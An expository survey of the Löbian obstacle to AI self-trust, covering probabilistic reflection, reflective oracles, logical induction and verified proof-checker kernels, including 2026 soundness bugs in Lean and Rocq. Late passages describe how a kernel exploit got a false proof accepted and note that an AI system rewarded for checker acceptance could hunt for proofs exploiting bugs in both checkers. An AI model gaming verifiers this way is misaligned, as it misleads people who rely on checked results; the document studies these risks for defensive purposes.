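Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do. But he did not accept that relying on heuristics made the research unnecessary, because heuristics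 that approximate a failing method of reasoning will probably fail too.

The procrastination paradox partly supports this reply, because it also affected a system that used probabilities. It does not show that trained AI systems will make the same mistake. An agent that learns from experience could notice that the button is still unpressed, whereas the agent in the paradox ignores its past delays.

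Proof has an advantage over ordinary evidence when an agent makes a great many changes to itself. To keep the total risk from a billion changes below 1%, the average risk per change must be below one in 100 billion, which testing can hardly establish. This advantage matters less if the agent makes few changes or if someone can detect and reverse the bad ones.

Soares's reply included comments that Yudkowsky had written before the reviews to defend the wider research programme. Yudkowsky expected the methods that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, and thought that complicated proofs were often a sign of confusion about the subject. He thought the main benefit of current work was stating open problems clearly enough for others to recognise them. This is a reason to study the Löbian obstacle even if no AI ever meets it in its original form.

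In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's effort to describe reasoning and decision-making from first principles, which had Vingean reflection as one of its four main topics. He disagreed that such descriptions would probably apply to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people approve of. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's work would significantly help researchers build safe AI if they did little other safety research, and about a 10% chance given the other research he expected. He still favoured funding some of it, partly because few others would.

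Soares replied that MIRI did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be literally proven safe. He was more concerned about small early design mistakes that later become very hard to correct. He compared these to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

By Soares's own account, the dispute was less about the theorem than about whether people can make advanced AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons. The Löbian obstacle provides little evidence on that question.

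### A limited number of successors

The second internal reviewer also questioned whether an agent must be able to justify an endless line of successors. Designers could start with enough reflection axioms for any chosen number of generations. T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, for instance, would allow a million rewrites. Or an agent could improve some of its parts while proving only a few weak properties of them.

Soares replied that MIRI had tried dividing the agent into parts and found that this did not help. He accepted that a large finite supply of axioms helps in a sense, but regarded it as treating a symptom. MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and was not planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic.

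The reviewer's suggestion seems a reasonable answer for someone who had to build a proof-based agent. Its main drawback is that the designers must accept stronger axioms at the start. For ZFC, a standard assumption about very large sets implies that every finite stage is consistent.

### Conditional trust

Perhaps a parent only has to prove that if its own reasoning is reliable, so is its successor's. Approval would then not require an unconditional proof. Let R be a sentence expressing the parent's reliability, such as Con(T), and suppose the parent takes an action a whenever T ⊢ R → Safe(a).

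T proves R → Safe(a) exactly when T + R proves Safe(a), so this agent behaves like one that uses T + R. If its successor follows the same rule, the parent has to show that whatever T + R proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem applies to T + R as it did to T, so the parent faces the same obstacle for any choice of R. If R states that T + R itself is reliable, then T + R is inconsistent and the agent approves every action.

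Conditional trust is enough in other situations. With a suitable R, an agent that uses T + R can approve a successor that uses T alone, so here too each generation uses a weaker theory than the last. People who already believe that T is sound, such as the agent's designers, can also approve a successor after checking that it acts only on proofs in T, because the obstacle applies only to the agent's own judgement.

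### Trust shown in use

An agent that acts on its own proofs in T already relies on T without a proof that T is sound. Some people conclude that the obstacle is an illusion. They argue that trust in T is a belief about how T's sentences relate to the world, which T cannot fully express, and that an agent should rely on proofs in T no matter who finds them. They reject the premise that an agent must prove its successor's reasoning sound before building it.

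The usual reply is that believing T is sound would not change what the agent does unless its designers also changed its rule for choosing actions. If the robot at the chemical plant takes only actions that it can prove safe, it still cannot install the new program.

Some changes are disastrous. Suppose the designers call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable:

Acceptable(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □Acceptable(a).

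Then T ⊢ □Acceptable(a) → Acceptable(a) by definition. By Löb's theorem, T proves that every action is acceptable, including opening the valve.

A narrower rule avoids this problem. The agent may take an action if T proves either that the action is safe or that it only installs a successor with this same rule. If T is sound, no agent in the line takes a harmful action. The agent does not need to prove that T is sound, because the designers already trusted T when they wrote the second permission into the rule. But that permission does not cover a successor with a better rule. It also lets every agent leave the button for its successor to press, so the button may never be pressed. The rule therefore suits prohibitions better than tasks.

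### Trust as having no wish to interfere

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, an AI and its successor, or a person and an AI. The agents in the paper maximise expected utility, so they need not prove that a successor is safe. Demski et al. credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

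Many ordinary agents do not trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you receive $100 only if the predictor foresees that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average, but after heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent that would refuse after heads therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay.

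Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent selects a policy that specifies an action for every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, so the two are equally good.

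They consider this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous computation. It never has to trust a later choice that it cannot predict, so the theorem does not meet the Vingean reflection requirement.

In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but its separate choices can produce a worse result than it could have achieved. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. An agent like this could benefit from modifying itself to choose a whole policy.

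Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions at least as good. They concede that their result depends mostly on this assumption, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. They therefore propose a weaker set of assumptions. One is that the agent expects whichever later action turns out best to be worth at least as much as any particular action it could name now.

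*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows this expectation to be wrong by a small amount, ε, and finds that the conclusion is then wrong by at most ε. If the bound holds for every available self-modification, none looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. For the agent to trust itself fully, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, which the argument does not guarantee.

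These theorems avoid the Löbian obstacle by dropping the requirement of proof. They do not establish that an agent is safe, since one with harmful goals could satisfy the assumptions and have no wish to change. Demski has since turned to a question closer to the work of AI companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, he now models human scientific progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners and asks when one should trust the other.

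Two papers from 2026 connect the Löbian obstacle with self-improving AI. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses Kleene's recursion theorem to study the limits of verifying that a proposed modification improves an agent, and discusses the obstacle as related work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It describes the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, which is too strong, because a parent can fully certify a successor that uses a suitably weaker theory or follows a fixed policy whose effects the parent can prove safe.

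## Replacing proof of one's own reliability with probability

Soares and one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that a reasoner using probabilities might avoid the Löbian obstacle. But the diagonal lemma also produces a sentence G equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1/2", and a system that reasons about its own probabilities must assign G a probability. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators found three ways to do this without contradiction.

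### A language with its own probability function

By Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that a language can nevertheless contain a symbol for its own probability function, a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

The construction starts with a theory T and adds a new symbol P to its language. A probability function assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1. The function is coherent if it comes from giving weights to the structures that satisfy T's axioms. A sentence's probability is then the total weight of the structures in which it is true, so T's theorems have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.

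Write P(φ) for the number that the function assigns to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the symbol as it occurs inside a sentence. Coherence alone does not connect the two. The function could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 0". The reflection condition rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Now let G be a sentence with T ⊢ G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2.

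1. Suppose P(G) < 1/2. By the condition, "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2" has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(G) > 1/2. By the condition, "P(⌜G⌝) > 1/2" has probability 1. This sentence implies ¬G, so P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. So P(G) = 1/2.

The third case is stable because the condition applies only to intervals with 1/2 strictly inside them. The function gives probability 1 to "0.499 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.501", and does the same for any narrower interval around 1/2. But it gives "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", which is G, only probability 1/2. In half of the structures, by weight, P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2 by less than any positive fraction. Such structures contain extra "numbers" like those Artemov's argument about Con(PA) relies on.

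This small error can make the function assign probability 1 to a false statement. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* applies the same reasoning to any threshold up to and including 1. If F is equivalent to "P(⌜F⌝) < 1", then P(F) = 1, so the function assigns probability 1 to the false claim that F's probability is below 1. The condition therefore cannot also hold in reverse.

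Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some coherent function satisfies the reflection condition. For any coherent function Q, take all the true statements about Q's values of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", and let S(Q) be the set of coherent functions that give each of them probability 1. A function satisfies the reflection condition if it belongs to its own set. The theorem applies because each set S(Q) is non-empty and contains the averages of its members, and the sets vary with Q without sudden gaps. The argument would not work for truth values, because the average of "true" and "false" is not a truth value.

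No program can compute this function. If one could, another program could go through the sentences one by one, adding each sentence or its negation to T while keeping the probability of the whole collection above zero. The result would be a complete and consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The function also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection condition, because a contradiction would follow. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the function cannot give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a reflection principle stated in its own language. The researchers had hoped to strengthen such a system by repeatedly conditioning on its own reliability, but a system can only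 condition on a claim to which it gives positive probability. Like Con(T), the reflection principle can be true of a system that cannot adopt it.

The construction also does not solve the successor problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe this probabilistic system as subject to the procrastination paradox.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program stops, but not whether a program that consults the oracle stops. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removes this restriction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

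Consider programs that can flip coins, consult the oracle, and eventually return 0 or 1. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a rational number p, and it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, at random.

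Suppose a machine M queries an oracle about whether M's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and M would always return 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would answer 0 and M would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, which is what results if the oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss.

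Fallenstein and colleagues show that consistent answers exist for a finite list of questions by turning the list into a game. Each question has one player, who chooses 0 or 1, perhaps at random. The player for the question (M, p) receives p for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player receives the probability that M returns 1 when the players' choices serve as the oracle's answers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the player chooses 1 if M's probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and may randomise if the two are equal. These are the rules for a reflective oracle. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, as John Nash proved with a fixed-point theorem.

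The full construction adds players to supply the independent answers a program needs when it sends the oracle the same question several times. The extra players' payoffs force them to copy the original players' probabilities. This proof also requires that each program consult the oracle a limited number of times and send it only questions on the list. A more general proof covers all questions at once.

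### Agents that model one another

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, the loser should have chosen differently, so they cannot both predict perfectly. If each program instead tries to run the other, neither finishes.

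An agent with a reflective oracle can avoid both problems. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities, between 0 and 1, that result from simulating the world with the agent taking action 0 or action 1. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The average of this over the chance events in the simulation is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about E and 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. The simulated world contains the other agent, but that agent also only asks the oracle a question, so the simulation finishes.

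Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time. Game theorists usually list the players separately from the rest of the situation, but these agents simulate an opponent as another part of the world. When a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the reflective oracle, not on their reasoning.

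In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each of these agents calculates the effect of its own action while holding the other's choice fixed. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, whereas two FairBots would cooperate and get 2 each. Agents that predict each other do not necessarily cooperate.

Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute the oracle's answers to a finite list of questions that meets the conditions above, but no program can compute its answers to all questions. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs.

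A parent and successor can share an oracle, so no generation has to use a weaker one than the last. However, *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that an infinite line of such agents may leave a button unpressed forever. Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n must press it if bₙ₊₁ < 1, and may press it or not if bₙ₊₁ = 1.

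1. Suppose bₙ < 1. Since bₙ also covers every later agent, bₙ₊₁ < 1.
2. Agent n therefore presses the button, which makes bₙ = 1 and contradicts the supposition.
3. So bₙ = 1 for every n.

The values satisfy the oracle's rules even if no agent presses the button, because each value depends on the next and there is no last one. Making later rewards count for less is again a possible repair. Commenters on the post doubted that the infinite case matters in practice. If there is a last agent, it has no later agent to rely on and presses the button, so the difficulty affects only goals without a deadline.

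### Logical induction

A coherent probability function gives every theorem probability 1, however long the proof, but a real computer may have a program for calculating the 87,653rd digit of π and not yet have run it. If the computer starts with computable probabilities and updates them on each theorem it proves, they can swing back and forth for ever. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced an algorithm that avoids this and described it as a market.

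On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price serves as the sentence's probability. A separate process publishes theorems, and by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that tries to profit from bad prices. On day n, it has at most some fixed power of n in time to write a trading strategy. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. To measure gains and losses, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares in every way compatible with the theorems published so far.

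The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. For example, if it always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share each day. Each share is worth a dollar once the theorem is published, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

The algorithm limits each trader's budget and combines all the traders into one. On day n it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain over all days is then at most a dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the strategies are continuous. Without continuity, a trader could buy G below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so no price would be stable.

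For a sequence of sentences Gₙ, each equivalent to "the price of Gₙ on day n is less than 1/2", the price on day n approaches 1/2 and gets so close that no trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below.

The inductor also develops limited trust in the theory whose theorems it receives. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1, even if f grows too fast for anyone to check all those proofs. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it.

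### What the self-trust theorem establishes

Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly, and let f(n) be a day after n that is not too hard to compute. Let pₙ be a threshold, and let wₙ be a weight that depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). The weight is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, and rises continuously to 1 as the price goes a small amount above pₙ. Write Eₙ for an expected value according to the inductor's prices on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

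Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ approaches 0 as n grows. Roughly, if we ask the inductor today how likely φₙ is, given that it will later price φₙ above 95 cents, the answer is at least about 95%. This is so even if today's price is low.

This resembles the reflection schema, with a high later probability in place of a proof. The trust is approximate, so Löb's theorem does not turn it into a contradiction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, says the inductor has only "limited-precision access" to its future beliefs.

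The gradual weight is essential. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is less than 1/2". If we tell the inductor that the later price will be at least 1/2, it correctly concludes that φₙ is false. An exact version of the theorem would instead require it to give φₙ a probability of at least about 1/2. With the gradual weight, the inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still expect them to be wrong in such a case.

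The guarantee is also weaker than the rough version suggests. It concerns long sequences of sentences and doesn't bound the error for a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues add that no program can compute how quickly their inductors converge. If the inductor considers a later price above pₙ less and less likely, so that Eₙ(wₙ) approaches 0, both sides of the inequality become negligible and the theorem implies nothing about φₙ. The theorem also links present beliefs to later beliefs, not to the truth. Other theorems link beliefs to the truth. For example, if a program can quickly list a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches $1.

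Logical induction is computable, although far too slow to use. It covers part of the successor problem, because an inductor trusts its later versions, which have more theorems and more computing time, even though it cannot reproduce their reasoning. The theorem does not cover a successor with a different design. A logical inductor also does not choose actions. An agent built around one would have to predict what would happen if it took an action that it may already have proved it will not take. Garrabrant and colleagues list this kind of question as an open problem, because they have no guarantee that the inductor's answers are reasonable when the assumption contradicts what it has proved.

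### Learning about a world that contains the learner

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* start with a program that describes their world, including the other agents. An agent that has to learn about its opponents needs a "grain of truth", meaning that it initially gives positive probability to what they actually do. This is hard because each opponent is also learning, and may be too complex to appear among the agent's hypotheses. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve this problem in 2016.

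*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends and tidies this solution. Its strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can revise its answer until it settles on the right one, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled. Some of these strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even when the players do not know at the start which game they are playing. This brings reflective oracles closer to computation, though a player with a deadline could still act on an answer that the program would later have revised.

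*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to agents that predict the whole universe, themselves included. Such an agent averages the predictions of many possible universes, some of which contain agents that use the same average, so the average depends on itself. The paper defines an oracle that answers questions about the average and proves that one exists, including for the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions.

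### The price of giving up certainty

Probability functions, reflective oracles and logical inductors allow sentences like G, which Tarski's levels of language exclude. They avoid contradiction by giving up an exact answer where that answer would refute itself, though probability functions and reflective oracles still allow the procrastination paradox. With these methods, an agent that rewrites itself many times also loses the main advantage of proof. A theorem that its errors will eventually vanish does not limit the risk of any particular change if nobody can compute when they will.

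## Whether a proof checker should be verified by itself or by others

Proof assistants are probably the best test of what a reasoning system gains by examining itself, because several have checked proofs about their own logic and code. The question of who should verify them is more pressing now that AI writes more proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that often nobody has done so systematically.

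Someone who relies on a checked proof can doubt that the theory is consistent or that the program follows the theory's rules. Because of the second incompleteness theorem, the theory cannot resolve the first doubt by proving its own consistency, but a prover can still verify the program if the proof assumes the theory is consistent.

### Higher-order logic inside HOL

Harrison, who had doubted the practical value of reflection, tried this in 2006 with HOL Light. He described the logic's formulas and rules inside HOL Light, gave them a meaning in terms of sets, and proved that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods. To complete a consistency proof, he had to either weaken the theory he was studying or strengthen the one he was using. He did both:

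- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite collection of objects, is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, which provides a larger universe of sets, proves that HOL is consistent.

Neither result would convince someone who doubts the axioms. But a mistake in one of the other rules, such as mishandling variables, would probably have blocked both proofs.

Harrison's model left out the rules for defining new constants and types. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added them in *HOL with Definitions* and proved that an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a version of the programming language ML, follows the rules of the logic.

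Fallenstein and Kumar built on this work when they implemented reflection in HOL4, a related prover. Because of Löb's theorem, they needed an extra assumption to prove □φ → φ for sentences that HOL had not already proved. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set far bigger than any that HOL's own axioms provide. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Use the large cardinal to construct a model of HOL, a structure in which all its axioms are true.
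2. HOL's rules preserve truth, so any φ that HOL proves is true in this model.
3. For the particular φ, a program generates a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.
4. So if HOL proves φ, then φ.

Here □ covers only proofs that do not use the new assumption, so a stronger theory justifies trust in a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals for model polymorphism, in which each agent approves a successor that uses the same theory.

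### Lean4Lean and MetaRocq

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker that is written in Lean and closely copies the official one. On a single thread, it took 59 minutes to check Lean's main mathematical library and the packages that library depends on, compared with 45 minutes for the C++ kernel.

Carneiro also wrote Lean's rules as definitions in Lean, to prove that the checker obeys them. The proof so far covers the checker's four central functions. One checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, two simplify expressions, and one works out an expression's type. Any answer these functions return is correct according to the rules, provided that some conjectures about the rules hold. One conjecture is that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis contained a proof of this, but one of the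 proof's lemmas is wrong.

The proof does not yet cover inductive types, data types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. It also leaves out the function that adds new definitions and theorems to the library, and nobody can use the kernel without that function.

The unfinished proof has already exposed a bug in the official kernel. To save time, Lean stores a few bits with each expression to record whether it contains variables. Carneiro could not prove that this record is always right, and worked backwards to find out why. An expression with about 16 million layers could overflow those bits. Lean would then print an error message but continue with the value 0, which means "no variables". The kernel could therefore treat two expressions with different variables as equal, which leads to a contradiction.

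This discovery did not depend on trusting Lean, because a failed proof pointed to the mistake and anyone could confirm it by constructing the contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug, but Carneiro reports that the fix does not resolve every problem and that the verification still relies on an unsound assumption about the stored bits.

Carneiro thinks incompleteness also makes it unlikely that Lean can prove the checker always halts, because such proofs usually need assumptions about as strong as the consistency of the theory itself. In any case, Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found expressions in theories like Lean's whose simplification never ends. Lean4Lean avoids the problem by stopping with an error after 1,000 nested calls.

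MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, differs in assuming termination as an axiom, and its proof that the checker is correct depends on that axiom. It also assumes that the guard checker, which decides whether recursive definitions are acceptable, is correct. Carneiro notes that this component has caused soundness bugs. MetaRocq has a proof that its checker never rejects a valid expression, which is not true of Lean's. But MetaRocq's checker lacks features needed to check Rocq's standard library.

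MetaRocq assumes that the test for recursive definitions works, and Lean4Lean has not yet verified the treatment of inductive types. These are two of the most complicated parts of the kernels.

### The failures of 2026

In March 2026, a search using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq. The people who ran it cautioned that expert help had been unequal across provers, so the number is a poor basis for comparing Rocq with the others. But the proofs show that Rocq still had soundness bugs despite years of heavy use and a partly verified checker alongside the official one.

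Lean had two well-publicised failures in July. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note of 22 July (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

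The second was the bug behind Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean (2026), in the note of 28 July, warns that it worked even with comparator. It concerned nested inductive types, in which a type appears inside another type. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The exploit worked as follows:

1. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type.
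2. Types can have parameters. If a parameter did not appear in any of the type's fields, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it.
3. The proof put a meaningless expression there. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the exploit for testing checkers, describes it as an operation that extracts a component of one kind of structure, applied to a value of an unrelated kind.
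4. From the type that resulted, the proof derived False.

Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly.

The independent checker nanoda did examine the parameter, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had a different bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type. The bad expression was of this kind, so nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

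Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types. Copying helps verification because a failed proof about the copy can reveal a mistake in the original, as happened with the overflow. But until the proof is complete, a close copy gives little independent protection. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the July bug too.

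Even a perfect kernel would not have prevented a later failure. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The fault was in a basic function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Small kernels and independent checkers

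In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) blames the Collatz failure on the size of Lean's kernel. In HOL and Isabelle, inductive types and recursive functions lie outside the kernel. Constructing them from a few basic axioms is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel. Paulson notes that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from how its kernel handles recursive functions.

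Lean's history supports this explanation. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, which translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Another bug, preserved in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, was in a table of expressions that the kernel had already found equal. The table identified expressions by short numerical fingerprints, so two different expressions with the same fingerprint could lead the kernel to accept a false equality.

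Paulson is also sceptical of independent checkers. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare does not work either. A checker like nanoda needs a stored copy of the entire proof, which an LCF-style prover does not have to keep. Paulson also knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a prover's kernel had missed.

De Moura draws the opposite lesson because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. After the failure, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them, so the second checker would have stopped proofs that exploited them. This does not quite contradict Paulson, because the AI system found these bugs by looking for them, not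 because nanoda had rejected a proof that someone was relying on.

A second checker helps more against honest mistakes than against proofs designed to fool it. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug in each of two separately written programs. But someone trying to get a false theorem accepted can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both, and so can an AI system rewarded whenever the checkers accept its output.

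De Moura and Paulson also differ about what the kernel must withstand. In an LCF-style prover, the user's code and the kernel share a process, and the programming language's types protect the kernel from that code. De Moura objects that a determined attacker could alter the computer's memory or write files of compiled proofs directly, so he wants the kernel to check a stored proof in a separate process. For someone who writes honest proofs, Paulson's approach is simpler and has a better record, but De Moura's seems better suited to proofs from untrusted sources, which now include AI systems.

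A third possibility is to verify an LCF-style prover down to its machine code. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate". Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues, including Kumar, built in CakeML in 2022. They proved that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic, and the proof extends to Candle's machine code. They carried out the proof in HOL4, so a different prover checked it.

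### Lean's verified kernels

Lean's developers have since combined self-verification with outside checking. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory satisfies all of them. No structure satisfies False, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

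The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if con-leche is to be useful. Lean can easily prove that a checker that rejects everything never accepts False. But if Lean could prove, with no such assumption, that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts False, it would have proved its own consistency.

The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let through a bad proof about con-leche. But most bugs affect only unusual expressions, so a proof written for another purpose is unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident. Checking the same proof with kernels other than con-leche reduces the risk further.

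Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel. It executes about 31% fewer instructions on Lean's main library, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

The theorem covers only con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the software that runs the program could still produce a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would have to get past two different compilers. A single command now rechecks a project with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, Lean4Lean and the official kernel. De Moura expects Carneiro's verification of Lean4Lean to be complete within months.

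Very large projects are still hard to check from outside. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, about five times as many as Lean's main library, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura concedes that the present method of exporting a whole project to separate kernels does not scale to projects this large.

### Changing the rules through a gate

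Lean's verified kernels stay fixed while they run. Amin considers a system that changes its own rules, and divides it into three parts. The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer, which can be a person, a search program or an AI model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate is a small, trusted program that checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. As in an LCF-style prover, the proposer does not have to be trustworthy.

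Her example is a tower of interpreters like that of 3-Lisp. The user's program runs at level 0, and its interpreter runs at level 1. The interpreter keeps its rule for applying a function to inputs in an ordinary variable, base-apply, so the user's program can ask to replace it. In this notation the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. The expression (2 3 4) has no ordinary meaning, because 2 is not a function. A proposer can give it one:

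1. The proposed rule is: if the first item is a number, multiply it by the others, and otherwise do what the old rule did.
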